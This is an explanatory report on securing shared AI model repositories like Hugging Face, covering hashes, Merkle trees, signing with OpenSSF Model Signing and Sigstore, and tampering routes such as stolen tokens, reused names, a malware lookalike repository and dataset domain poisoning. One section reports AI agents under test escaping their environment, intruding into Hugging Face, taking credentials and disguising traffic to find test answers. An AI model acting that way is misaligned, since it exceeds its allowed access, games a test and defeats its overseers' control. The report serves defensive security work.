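# Signatures, public logs and consensus protocols for protecting shared AI model repositories

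## What a shared model repository is and how its files can be checked

A shared model repository is a named collection of files on a public hosting service, from which anyone can download a trained AI model or a dataset. A service that hosts many such repositories is called a hub. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine learning files, lists Hugging Face, Kaggle, ModelScope and the ONNX Model Zoo among the popular ones. Hugging Face is the largest of those for which this report has counts, and it has grown quickly. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found 996,939 model repositories there in August 2024, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* now lists over 3 million, and another million datasets.

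According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the people who train a large model are usually not the people who use it. A hospital or a start-up downloads the files from a hub and builds on them, so one altered file can reach everyone who downloads it afterwards. Several techniques make such a change easier to notice or harder to carry out. Cryptographic signatures let a downloader check who released a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Public logs record releases where outsiders can monitor them. Approval rules and consensus protocols prevent any one person or machine from changing the record alone. These techniques concern where files come from, not whether the model behaves well, and much of the confusion about signing comes from mixing up the two.

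### What a repository holds and what its name points to

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers set during training. They can't be used on their own. A configuration file records the shape of the network, a tokenizer splits text into the units the network processes, and a chat template arranges a conversation into the format used in training. Many repositories also contain program code and a model card, which documents the model's uses and limits.

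On Hugging Face, all this is stored in a Git repository. Git, the version-control program that most software developers use, stores each saved state of a folder as a commit that links to the previous one. Git handles files of many gigabytes poorly, so Hugging Face keeps the weights in separate storage and leaves a small pointer file in the repository, according to its *Xet* documentation.

Developers fetch a model by a two-part name, made up of the author and the model. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the example AIOrg/Translator_v1, where AIOrg is the user or organisation that published the model. A new account cannot take an author name that already exists. The name identifies a repository but not a version of it. To choose a version, a program can add a revision, which may be a branch, a tag or a commit hash, according to Hugging Face's *Hub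 Python Library documentation*.

The choice matters more than it may seem to. A branch is a movable label; the usual one, "main", points to whatever the owner saved last. A tag such as "v1.0" looks permanent, but whoever controls the repository can delete it and attach it to other files. A commit hash is a string of characters that Git computes from the saved state itself, so different files produce a different string. The owner can delete a commit, in which case the download fails, but cannot put new files behind the old hash. (The hash must be complete: Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* warns that the seven-character abbreviation common among programmers does not work.)

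A program that requests author/model on Monday and again on Friday may receive two different models, even if nobody has changed the program. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad practices in software that uses language models, lists this problem under "No Model Version Pinning" and recommends recording an immutable identifier for every run. Bandit, which scans Python code for security faults, treats it as a vulnerability. Its rule *B615* flags any download from Hugging Face that names no revision, or names only "main" or a version tag, because an attacker who controls the repository could serve malicious files under the same label.

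The worked examples from here on use an invented repository, example-lab/example-7b, which has five maintainers. It holds a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights total 14 GB, split into two 7 GB files. The repository also contains a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. The weights are a realistic size. *ASCENT* (2026), a paper on long-context language models, records 15,231,271,888 bytes in four weight files for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a real model of the same class.

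### Hashes, and where a trustworthy hash comes from

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from a file. The most widely used procedure, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, and even the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated output. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but with 2^256 possible hashes, nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair.

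Content addressing means naming data by its hash. A content address identifies the data itself, unlike an ordinary name or web address, which identifies a place whose contents can change. Git uses content addressing throughout. It computes the commit hash from a record that includes the hash of the folder listing, the listing includes the hash of each file, and the pointer file that stands in for the weights includes their hash. Changing one weight therefore changes every hash in this chain, up to the commit hash.

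These measures protect only people who do the comparison. The *ASCENT* experiments are an example of the full procedure in ordinary research. Their configuration files fix the commit for each model and record the SHA-256 hash of the weight files. The software hashes the files again before loading them and stops if any hash differs from the recorded one.

But users need to get the expected hash from somewhere, and the obvious place is the download page. Suppose the maintainers of the example repository list the hashes of their files in the model card. An attacker who steals one maintainer's password can upload a changed weight file and replace the listed hash with the hash of the new file. Every user who checks the file will then find that it matches. The listed hash can still be used to detect a damaged download or tampering by someone who can change the file but not the page, but it offers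 no protection against someone who can change both.

Linux Mint, a free operating system, had a version of this problem in February 2016, when attackers broke into the project's website and pointed its download links to a copy with a back door. Hundreds of people downloaded it. The project then published checksums (hashes used to check files) so that users could test their copies. In *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, Lee objected that the page came over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could change the checksums as the page loaded. He also objected that the checksums used MD5, an old procedure for which people can make two files with the same hash. Lee advises against using its successor, SHA-1, for security too. Git still uses SHA-1 for commit hashes by default, though with an added test for known attacks. This is a reason to record SHA-256 hashes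 of the files as well as the commit hash.

One remedy is to get the hash earlier or from another source, as a team does when it writes the hash into its own configuration. This guards against later changes but doesn't help with the first download or a new version. For those, the user needs something that an attacker who controls the page cannot produce. This was available in the Linux Mint case because the attackers had compromised the publishing infrastructure but not the developers' keys, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Hacked Linux Mint*.

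### Signatures and certificates

Those keys come in pairs. The publisher generates a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a file, the publisher's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a short value, the signature. To check the signature, a user's software hashes the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a signature that passes this test without the private key. Because the signing step works on the hash, it takes as long for 14 GB of weights as for a one-line text, though reading and hashing the larger file takes longer.

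The attacker with the stolen password can replace the weight file and its printed hash, but can't produce a valid signature for the new file if the private key was stored elsewhere. However, the user needs the right public key to check the signature. If that key is on the same page, the attacker can generate a new key pair, sign the altered file and replace the old public key with the new one. The altered file then passes the user's check, just as it did with the printed hash. Schorlemmer, Burmane and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Provenance Before Coding*, describe this as a lasting weakness of traditional signing, because people share keys through key servers and file downloads, many of which give no strong assurance of who created the key.

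A certificate is a signed statement, from a party the user already trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given person or organisation. Web browsers rely on certificates when they connect to a bank. The parties that issue them are called certificate authorities. The user's software stores the public keys of a few authorities and uses them to check certificates for publishers it has never dealt with. Only this handful of keys has to arrive safely, instead of one for every publisher. However, if an authority issues a certificate to the wrong person, by mistake or under pressure, that person can sign under somebody else's name.

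A user must also know whose signature to expect. An attacker may hold a genuine certificate in their own name, and files signed under it will pass the mathematical test. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry body called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore has consumers first compare the signer's identity with their organisation's policy, then check that the files match.

### One hash for many files

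If each file in a release is signed separately, an attacker can combine a validly signed configuration from March with validly signed weights from June. CoSAI recommends a single signature over a manifest, a list of every file in the release with its hash. A related construction, the Merkle tree, condenses the list into a single root hash, so that someone can later check one file against the root without having the others. Public logs depend on Merkle trees. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives an exact definition, which was written for logs of website certificates but applies to any data.

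Each leaf of the tree is the hash of the byte 0 followed by one file's contents. Each pair of neighbouring values then forms a node, which is the hash of the byte 1 followed by the left value and then the right value. The pairing repeats until one value is left.

SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash with results from 0 to 96. It offers no security, but it shows the structure. A number represents the contents of each file. The leaf rule multiplies that number by 7, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The node rule adds twice the left value, five times the right value, and 3, then keeps the remainder after division by 97. The leaves for four files in the example repository are as follows.

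| File | Contents | Leaf |
|---|---|---|
| First weight file | 20 | 44 |
| Second weight file | 45 | 25 |
| Configuration | 8 | 57 |
| Tokenizer | 61 | 40 |

The values for the two weight files combine to 2 × 44 + 5 × 25 + 3 = 216, which leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 97. The values for the configuration and the tokenizer combine to 2 × 57 + 5 × 40 + 3 = 317, which leaves 26. Combining these two remainders gives 2 × 22 + 5 × 26 + 3 = 177, which leaves 80 as the root.

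If someone changes the configuration from 8 to 11, its leaf becomes 78, the node above it becomes 68, and the root becomes 96. Anyone who holds the old root, 80, will see that the release has changed. An attacker could quickly find other contents that produce the root 80 with the toy hash, but no practical method is known for doing this with SHA-256.

A user who trusts the root can check the configuration without downloading the 14 GB of weights. This takes two more values, the tokenizer's leaf (40) and the node over the weights (22). From the configuration's contents (8), the user computes its leaf (57), then the node above it (26), then the root (80). This saves few hashes when there are only a few files, but in a tree of a million entries, about twenty values are enough.

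The hash input starts with byte 0 for a leaf and byte 1 for a node, so a file can't pass as a node. Without these bytes, an attacker could write the two middle hashes one after the other into a single file, and that file's hash would equal the root hash of the four-file release.

The tree doesn't yet include the chat template, so anybody could rewrite the template and the root would still be 80. A root hash commits only to the files in the tree. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap, which exists because publishers commonly sign the weights and treat templates and configuration as editable extras. According to the paper, signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack. In the tree, the template is added on the right as a fifth file. If its contents are 30, its leaf is 17, and the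 new root is 2 × 80 + 5 × 17 + 3 = 248, which leaves a remainder of 54.

### Agreeing on one record

If a single organisation keeps the record of which root hash belongs to which release, it can rewrite that record. Several organisations can each keep a copy instead, but the copies may diverge because messages arrive late or in different orders, machines break down, and two maintainers may submit conflicting releases at the same moment. A consensus protocol is a procedure by which several computers agree on one sequence of records even though some of them fail or send false information. The computers exchange proposals and votes, and each adds a record only when enough of the others have confirmed it. A participant that may behave arbitrarily, for instance by reporting different releases to different computers, is called Byzantine. Protocols built to withstand such behaviour do so only while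 Byzantine participants stay below a fixed share of the total. The agreement covers the contents and order of the record, not whether the recorded models are safe.

### Integrity, authenticity and safety

Integrity, authenticity and safety are separate properties of a downloaded model. Integrity means that the bytes are unchanged since some reference point, such as the moment of signing. Authenticity means that they come from the expected publisher. Safety means that using them does no harm. Hashes and signatures help check integrity and authenticity, but somebody has to examine the model to assess its safety.

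The example repository shows how a release can have some of these properties and lack others. If an employee of the hub corrects a spelling mistake in the chat template after the maintainers have signed the release, its integrity is lost, but the model is as safe as before. If a stranger copies the release into a repository with a similar name and signs it with their own key, the files match that signature but do not come with the five maintainers' authority. If the maintainers unknowingly train the next version on a dataset that an outsider has poisoned, and then sign the result, every check succeeds even though the model is dangerous.

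Checking a signature detects only changes made since the files were signed. If an insider alters the weights after training but before the maintainers sign, the maintainers will certify the altered weights as the genuine release. CoSAI therefore advises producers to sign as early as possible.

The organisations that promote model signing mostly state its scope carefully. Google (2025) offers users a way to verify that the model in an application is exactly the one its developers created. CoSAI writes that signing does not inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Schorlemmer and colleagues likewise note that ordinary software may be correctly signed and still be full of bugs. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing standard for models, cites a case in which malware was trusted because it was signed, although nobody had verified that the content was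 safe.

A publisher can also sign a statement about safety. CoSAI provides for signed claims that a model has a certain property, such as a score on a named test. The signature identifies who made the claim and stops anyone else from altering it undetected. However, it will verify even if the test was poor or the publisher is lying.

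## How models and datasets in open repositories are tampered with

An attacker can change a model at several points between its publisher and its users. They may control the network or an intermediate copy, a maintainer's account, the hub, or the name under which users request the model. For some datasets, they may control the websites that hold the contents. Each position lets the attacker alter different things and leaves the downloader different signs of it. (A harmful model from its real author is a separate problem, since nobody has tampered with it.)

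Attackers usually either add code that takes over the user's computer or change the weights or training data so that the model behaves differently. The model file itself can contain the code. Pickle, a Python format that PyTorch and other tools use to store models, can hold instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the precautions at five hubs. Hugging Face scans every upload for malware, lists suspicious modules in pickle files, and searches for accidentally uploaded passwords and keys. Kaggle doesn't publicly document any malware or pickle scanning of user-contributed models. The researchers also found six previously unknown flaws in loading methods that their developers promote as secure, and each flaw let a model file run code of the attacker's choice. Malware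 scanners look for code, so they can't detect tampering that only changes the weights in a well-formed file.

### The network and mirrors

Hugging Face sends files over encrypted connections, and the user's software checks the site's certificate before accepting them. Someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi therefore can't alter a download without a false certificate. But encryption only protects the connection to the server that the software contacts, which may be a mirror, a server that keeps copies of popular files. Some organisations run mirrors to save bandwidth or because access to Hugging Face is slow or blocked. Anyone who runs a mirror, or breaks into it, can replace a file with a different one under the same name.

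Suppose a university mirror holds a copy of example-lab/example-7b, and an intruder replaces its second weight file. Students who download from the mirror receive the altered file under the right name and over an encrypted connection, while the hub's copy remains correct.

Requesting a particular commit may not protect the students, because a malicious server can return any files. They will notice the swap only if they check the hashes against an independent source, which is easy here because the hub still has the original.

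### A maintainer's account or token

An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can use the hub's ordinary functions. The attacker may not need the password, because programs that upload files usually use an access token instead, a long string of characters that serves the same purpose. Developers keep tokens on laptops, in scripts and on the servers that publish releases automatically, and an attacker can copy one from any of these places.

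A thief with a token that permits writing to example-lab/example-7b can upload new weights to "main", attach the tag "v1.0" to them and rewrite the model card to match. Downloaders see the correct page with its usual name and history, plus one more commit. The author's name on that commit is weak evidence of who made it, because Git records whatever name the committer enters. Programs that request an earlier commit by its full hash will still get the old files.

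The other four maintainers might spot a commit that none of them made, but only if they check for one. Signatures help only if the thief doesn't also have the signing key, and a maintainer who keeps the key and the token on the same laptop may lose both at once. A dishonest maintainer can already do everything the thief can, and can also sign.

The account an attacker needs to steal may be on a different site from the hub where the user found the model. PyTorch Hub, for example, loads models from GitHub repositories, as Digregorio and colleagues explain, so an attacker can change them with a stolen GitHub account.

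### The hub itself

An intruder who controls the hub's servers can change any repository without stealing a maintainer's password. They can also change the hashes on its pages, the upload dates and the commit list. They could send altered files to one company and the genuine files to everybody else. Showing users different versions of what should be one record is called a split view. It is hard to detect because each user sees a page that matches the files they received.

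AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems from 9 to 13 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents, which OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, had escaped their test environment and were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. It had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on the hub). As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

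On 27 July, Hugging Face published a much longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In the summary, Hugging Face reports that the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

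The agents had obtained credentials that would have allowed them to do more. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the Italian consultancy noze, describes three of them. One was a signing key with which the agents could make valid identity tokens. Another gave them administrator rights over several groups of internal servers. A third allowed them to write to the company's source code on GitHub, and they used it to submit a proposed change to probe the build system. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches there, and its published packages matched the expected hashes. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't mean that nobody had the access needed to publish one.

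The company's conclusion about public models is plausible, because the agents wanted test answers and altering somebody's weights would not have helped them. Investigators also recovered some of the agents' own logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions. But they could examine only the actions they recovered, and the agents had disguised their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after replicating the agents' encoding key.

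With some preparation, an outsider could have checked a single repository for tampering. Anyone who had recorded the hashes of example-7b before 9 July could download the files again and compare. The maintainers could compare the hub's copy with their own originals. A new user had neither earlier hashes nor originals, and could only rely on the company's word unless the maintainers had signed the release with a key kept outside the hub. Even a match covers only the files the hub sends now, not those it sent to somebody else on 11 July.

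Checking the whole hub would have required a dated record of every release, stored where the intruders couldn't reach it. Hugging Face's disclosure didn't mention one. Outside investigators later examined the incident. Breached.company (2026) counts four published accounts by 26 August, including one by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and reports that they corroborate each other on the forensics. Their agreement about what the agents did makes hidden tampering less likely, but it doesn't replace comparing the hub's files with the publishers' originals.

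### Abandoned names

An attacker can also take over an account name without breaking into anything. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study for Unit 42, found that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can then register the name.

Suppose example-lab closes its account. An attacker registers the name "example-lab", creates a repository called "example-7b" and uploads different files. Every program that still requests example-lab/example-7b by name then receives the attacker's model. The only warning sign for users is that their downloads fail between the deletion and the new registration.

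If a lab moves its models before closing its account, programs can switch to an attacker's model without a single failed download. Suppose another organisation takes over example-lab and transfers the repository to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working and nobody has a reason to edit them. If the old account is then closed and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's repository takes priority over the redirect, and those programs download the attacker's model instead of the genuine one.

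Saraf and Balassiano tried this against Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for running AI models. Both catalogues include models from Hugging Face. In the Vertex AI catalogue, the researchers found several models that Google still listed as verified for deployment, although their authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model under the original title. It contained a reverse shell, which is code that makes the machine running it connect to the attacker's server and accept commands.

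When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the dedicated container in which it ran, which had limited reach inside Google's cloud. The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the Azure endpoint, the service through which the customer's applications use the model. Those permissions gave them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. The researchers removed the back door from the repository after each demonstration.

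Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. This should catch names that stay vacant for a while, but an attacker who registers a name between two scans might escape it. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describe no comparable change by either company. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed.

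The exposure extended beyond cloud catalogues to GitHub, where a search found thousands of open-source projects that requested models under names an attacker could claim. Some of those names were in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, where developers may not think to look for them. Kaggle, which offers thousands of models that originated on Hugging Face, also listed several with reusable names. A Kaggle user could therefore receive an attacker's model without contacting Hugging Face.

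Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a specific commit. The attacker's new repository won't contain that commit unless the attacker has copied the old history, including the original files. They also advise organisations with sensitive systems to scan and verify a model, then keep a copy in storage they control. Either precaution has to be in place before the attacker takes over the name.

### Lookalike names

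Registering a name that resembles a well-known one is even easier. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). By 7 May a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which had no connection to OpenAI, was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. It reached first place before the hub disabled it.

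HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) gives the fullest account. The attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to the genuine documentation. Their instructions differed from the original only in telling users to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

The loader first produced fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested a checksum test. The function turned off security checks on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, further downloads then delivered an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attackers. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without any message.

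Because the command was on another site, the attackers could change what the malware did without changing the repository. The repository's files and commit hash would have stayed the same, so recording them would not have protected users.

The repository's page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer gives no number of victims, and its account doesn't support coverage that treated the download figure as one. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026), for example, estimated that 244,000 users had executed the loader.

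HiddenLayer said in its first advisory, while the repository was still online, that the download count was likely artificial. One script can download the same repository thousands of times, and even a genuine download doesn't mean that somebody ran the loader. The number of infected computers remains unknown.

Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical loader on 24 April. One of them used the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

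Comparing OpenAI's own repository with earlier hashes would not have revealed the attack, because no file there had changed. A signature check would have exposed the attackers only if the user's software was set to require OpenAI's signature, and a user who mistook Open-OSS for OpenAI might have set it to require Open-OSS's instead.

An infostealer can also let its operators take over real accounts. HiddenLayer told victims to replace every credential stored on the infected computer, including access tokens, and warned that attackers can use stolen login cookies to bypass multi-factor authentication. If a victim maintains a popular repository, the attackers can publish their next malicious file there, under a name that users have good reason to trust.

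### The sources from which a dataset is fetched

Some datasets contain only the web addresses of their data. A dataset of captioned images, for instance, may list a caption and an address for each image, because the images would take up too much storage or because copyright or privacy law prevents the maintainers from distributing them. Everyone who trains on the dataset downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. In the meantime, the owner of a website can put a different image at the same address.

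*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes split-view poisoning, in which a dataset's maintainers and the people who download it later see different contents. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them, so an attacker doesn't need to break into a website. The buyer controls every image downloaded from that domain, but not the captions, which are stored in the dataset's list of image links.

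To find out how much of a dataset an attacker could buy, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They ranked the buyable domains by the number of images per dollar. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. With $60, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million images.

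Such small shares can matter, since earlier experiments had shown that altering 0.01% of a dataset was often enough to plant errors of the attacker's choice in a model trained on it. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker in those experiments could change the captions as well as the images. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this kind.

One proposed defense is for a dataset's maintainers to publish a hash of each image alongside its web address. The downloader's software hashes every image it receives and discards those that don't match. This keeps out images substituted by an attacker who has bought the domain, but it also discards harmless images that a website has resized, cropped or saved in another format. The maintainers need to compute the hashes when they collect the images. If they add them years later, after an attacker has bought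 some of the domains, the hashes will match the attacker's images and the software will accept them.

The prices and expired domains are now out of date, and the defences have changed too. Six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended hash checks after the researchers contacted their maintainers. The researchers also supplied patches that added support for these checks to the most popular downloading program. A dataset stored in full on a hub avoids the problem because its commit hash covers the data as well. If the repository holds only a list of addresses without hashes, a downloader can request the right commit, verify a genuine signature on the list and still receive images that the maintainers never saw.

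Hash checks don't help if an attacker changes the source before the maintainers copy it. Carlini and colleagues describe such an attack on datasets built from Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its articles. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when it will reach a page and edit that page just beforehand. The volunteers then correct the live article, but the snapshot keeps the malicious version, and copies of the snapshot pass the hash check. Carlini and colleagues suggested visiting pages in random order, or holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones.

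## How a model release is signed and verified

Many of these substitutions would fail if the user's software accepted only releases signed by the expected publisher. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a public specification for such signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any size and file format. The project publishes a free program, model_signing, which developers can run from the command line or call from Python code.

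### From five files to one signature

Suppose the maintainers of example-lab/example-7b have a finished release in one folder, and one of them runs the program's sign command on it. The program hashes every file, using SHA-256 unless the maintainer chooses another procedure. This is the slowest step because the program must read all 14 GB. The program then writes the manifest, which lists each file's path and hash. With the toy hash values from the Merkle tree example, the manifest looks like this.

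| Path | Hash |
|---|---|
| weights-1.safetensors | 44 |
| weights-2.safetensors | 25 |
| config.json | 57 |
| tokenizer.json | 40 |
| chat_template.jinja | 17 |

The program places the manifest in an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open framework for signed claims about software. Each statement has a subject, which identifies an item by its hash, and a predicate, which contains the claim about it. Other programs use a label called the predicate type to determine how to read the claim. OMS has its own predicate type, and a test result or training record would have a different one.

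Next, the program signs the statement. It uses elliptic-curve keys, but an older method called RSA shows the principle with smaller numbers. Suppose the statement's hash is 54, the maintainers' public key is the pair (119, 5), and their private key is 77. To sign, the program raises 54 to the power 77 and divides by 119. The remainder, 80, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 80 to the power 5 and divide by 119, which leaves a remainder of 54, the statement's hash.

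If an attacker edits the statement so that its hash becomes 70, the old signature still gives 54, so the check fails. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers as small as 119 and 5, but real keys are far too large for that.

The program stores the statement and its signature together in a format called the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, so users don't have to keep track of two files. It then wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a user needs to verify the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) has a diagram of these layers. The program saves the bundle as a single text file, named model.sig by default.

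This is a detached signature, which sits beside the model files and leaves them unchanged. It can't appear in its own manifest, because adding its hash would change the signature's contents.

The maintainers could instead pack everything into one archive and sign that, as publishers of operating systems often do. This would also stop an attacker from combining files from different releases. But Red Hat points out that a user who needed only some of the files would have to download and check the whole archive.

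### What the check catches

To verify a downloaded release, a user runs the verify command on the folder, supplying model.sig and the identity or key that the signature should match. The program first checks the signature, according to its accompanying description, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). If the signature is valid, the program hashes the downloaded files, builds a new manifest and compares it with the signed one. Any difference makes the check fail.

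| Change to the release | What the program finds |
|---|---|
| Someone changes one byte of config.json | The file's hash is 78 instead of 57 |
| Someone adds helper.py | The signed manifest has no entry for this path |
| tokenizer.json is missing | The signed manifest lists a file that isn't there |
| Someone swaps the names of the weight files | Both paths have the wrong hash |
| Someone changes config.json and corrects its hash in the manifest | The signature doesn't match the edited statement |

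Red Hat demonstrated the missing-file case by deleting config.json from a signed copy of Granite, an IBM language model. The program reported "Signature mismatch", which is a little misleading because the signature was intact and only the files had changed.

Harmless differences also cause verification to fail. It fails if a user saves notes in the folder, because this adds a file. It also fails if a user downloads the repository with Git but without its large files, because the small pointer files that replace the weights have different hashes. By default the program skips Git's own administrative files, which would otherwise cause many false alarms. It stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link (a folder entry that leads to a file stored elsewhere), unless the user has allowed such links. A failed check therefore means that the files differ from the signed release, and someone still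 has to find the cause.

An attacker may be able to get around the check without forging a signature. If the user's software loads unsigned models without a warning, the attacker can delete model.sig. An attacker who controls the hub can also replace the June release with the March release and its signature. The March release will still pass the check, even if the maintainers withdrew it because of a dangerous fault, so the user needs another way to tell which version is current.

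### Keys that the maintainers keep

The specification lets publishers choose how they sign. The options differ in what the publisher must protect and what the user must know beforehand.

| Option | What the publisher protects | What the user needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A private key file | The matching public key |
| Organisational certificate | A private key file | The authority's certificate and the signer's expected name |
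| Hardware key | The device and its PIN | The public key, or a certificate as above |
| Keyless signing | A login account | The account's identity, its login provider and Sigstore's public keys |

The simplest way to sign a release is with a bare key. The maintainers generate a key pair and publish the public key, which contains no name or expiry date. If five maintainers share the private key, each copy is another that could be stolen. Once a copy leaks, the maintainers have to generate a new key pair and get the new public key to every user safely.

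Organisational certificates suit a company that already runs its own certificate authority. Its computers trust that authority, so an employee can get a new key and certificate without anyone changing the settings on every machine. If a key leaks, the company must still make those machines reject its certificate. A publisher can also issue a certificate to itself, but then users must get that certificate from a trustworthy source, as they would a bare key. Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage such self-signed certificates.

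A hardware key, such as a USB security key, stores the private key on a separate device and signs without revealing it. An intruder who copies everything on a maintainer's laptop doesn't get the private key, but may be able to have the device sign an altered model while it is plugged in and unlocked. The program accepts the device's PIN in the signing command or from a file, which helps with automatic releases but leaves the PIN where an intruder may find it. Maintainers can combine hardware protection with a certificate, as Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* documentation explains.

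### Keyless signing

Sigstore is an open-source project that runs public services for signing software. Its keyless method uses a private key only once, so the maintainers have no key to store. The procedure has seven steps.

1. A maintainer runs the sign command, and a browser window opens for them to log in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
2. The login provider returns a signed token that identifies the account, using a standard called OpenID Connect.
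3. The program generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account. The certificate is valid for just long enough to sign one model.
5. The program signs the in-toto statement and discards the private key.
6. The program submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor returns a timestamp and a proof that the log contains the entry.
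7. The program saves the certificate and the log's response in model.sig with the signed statement.

The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone downloads the model, but the user's software only needs to confirm that the signature was logged while the certificate was valid. If a thief recovered the private key a week later and signed another model with it, the new log entry's timestamp would fall after the certificate expired, and the check would fail.

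A release server can also sign without a person logging in. For example, GitHub can run a publishing script automatically and issue a token for it. The certificate then identifies the signer by the script's location, including its repository and branch, instead of by a maintainer's e-mail address. Signing no longer involves the maintainers' laptops, but anyone who can change the script can now sign releases.

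Users of a keyless signature depend on several parties besides the maintainers:

- The login provider could issue a token in a maintainer's name to somebody else.
- Fulcio could issue a certificate to someone who never logged in.
- Rekor could record a false time, or confirm an entry that it hides from the public.
- The people who distribute model_signing could supply a version with the wrong public keys for Fulcio and Rekor, or one that accepts everything.

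A thief who takes over a maintainer's login account can sign as that maintainer, even if all of these parties are honest. With keyless signing, maintainers therefore have to guard an account instead of a key. If they log in to Sigstore through GitHub, a thief who has only their Hugging Face token still can't sign.

The log offers some protection against stolen accounts and false certificates, because each signature leaves a public entry that the real owner can notice. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for uses of their identity. The entry also makes the signer's identity public, which some employees may not want. A company can instead run its own private copies of Fulcio and Rekor, but its users then need a configuration file with those services' addresses and public keys.

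Mihai Maruseac, who leads the model-signing project, recommended keyless signing in a 2026 OpenSSF podcast, because signers don't have to store keys or deal with leaked ones. He described the other options as a stopgap for organisations that haven't adopted Sigstore or don't want to change their signing system and start signing models at the same time. This is a good argument for a small group like the five maintainers, but a weaker one for a company that already keeps its keys in well-guarded hardware.

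### Whose signature to expect

As with ordinary certificates, a valid keyless signature protects users only if they check who signed. Anyone with a Google account can sign an altered copy of example-7b, and the certificate, the log entry and the hashes will all pass verification.

The verify command requires the user to supply an identity and a login provider. The provider matters because someone else may have an account with the same name at a different provider. According to Sigstore, verification has "no sensible defaults", although signing does. A script that reads the identity from model.sig and passes it back to the verify command will accept anybody's signature.

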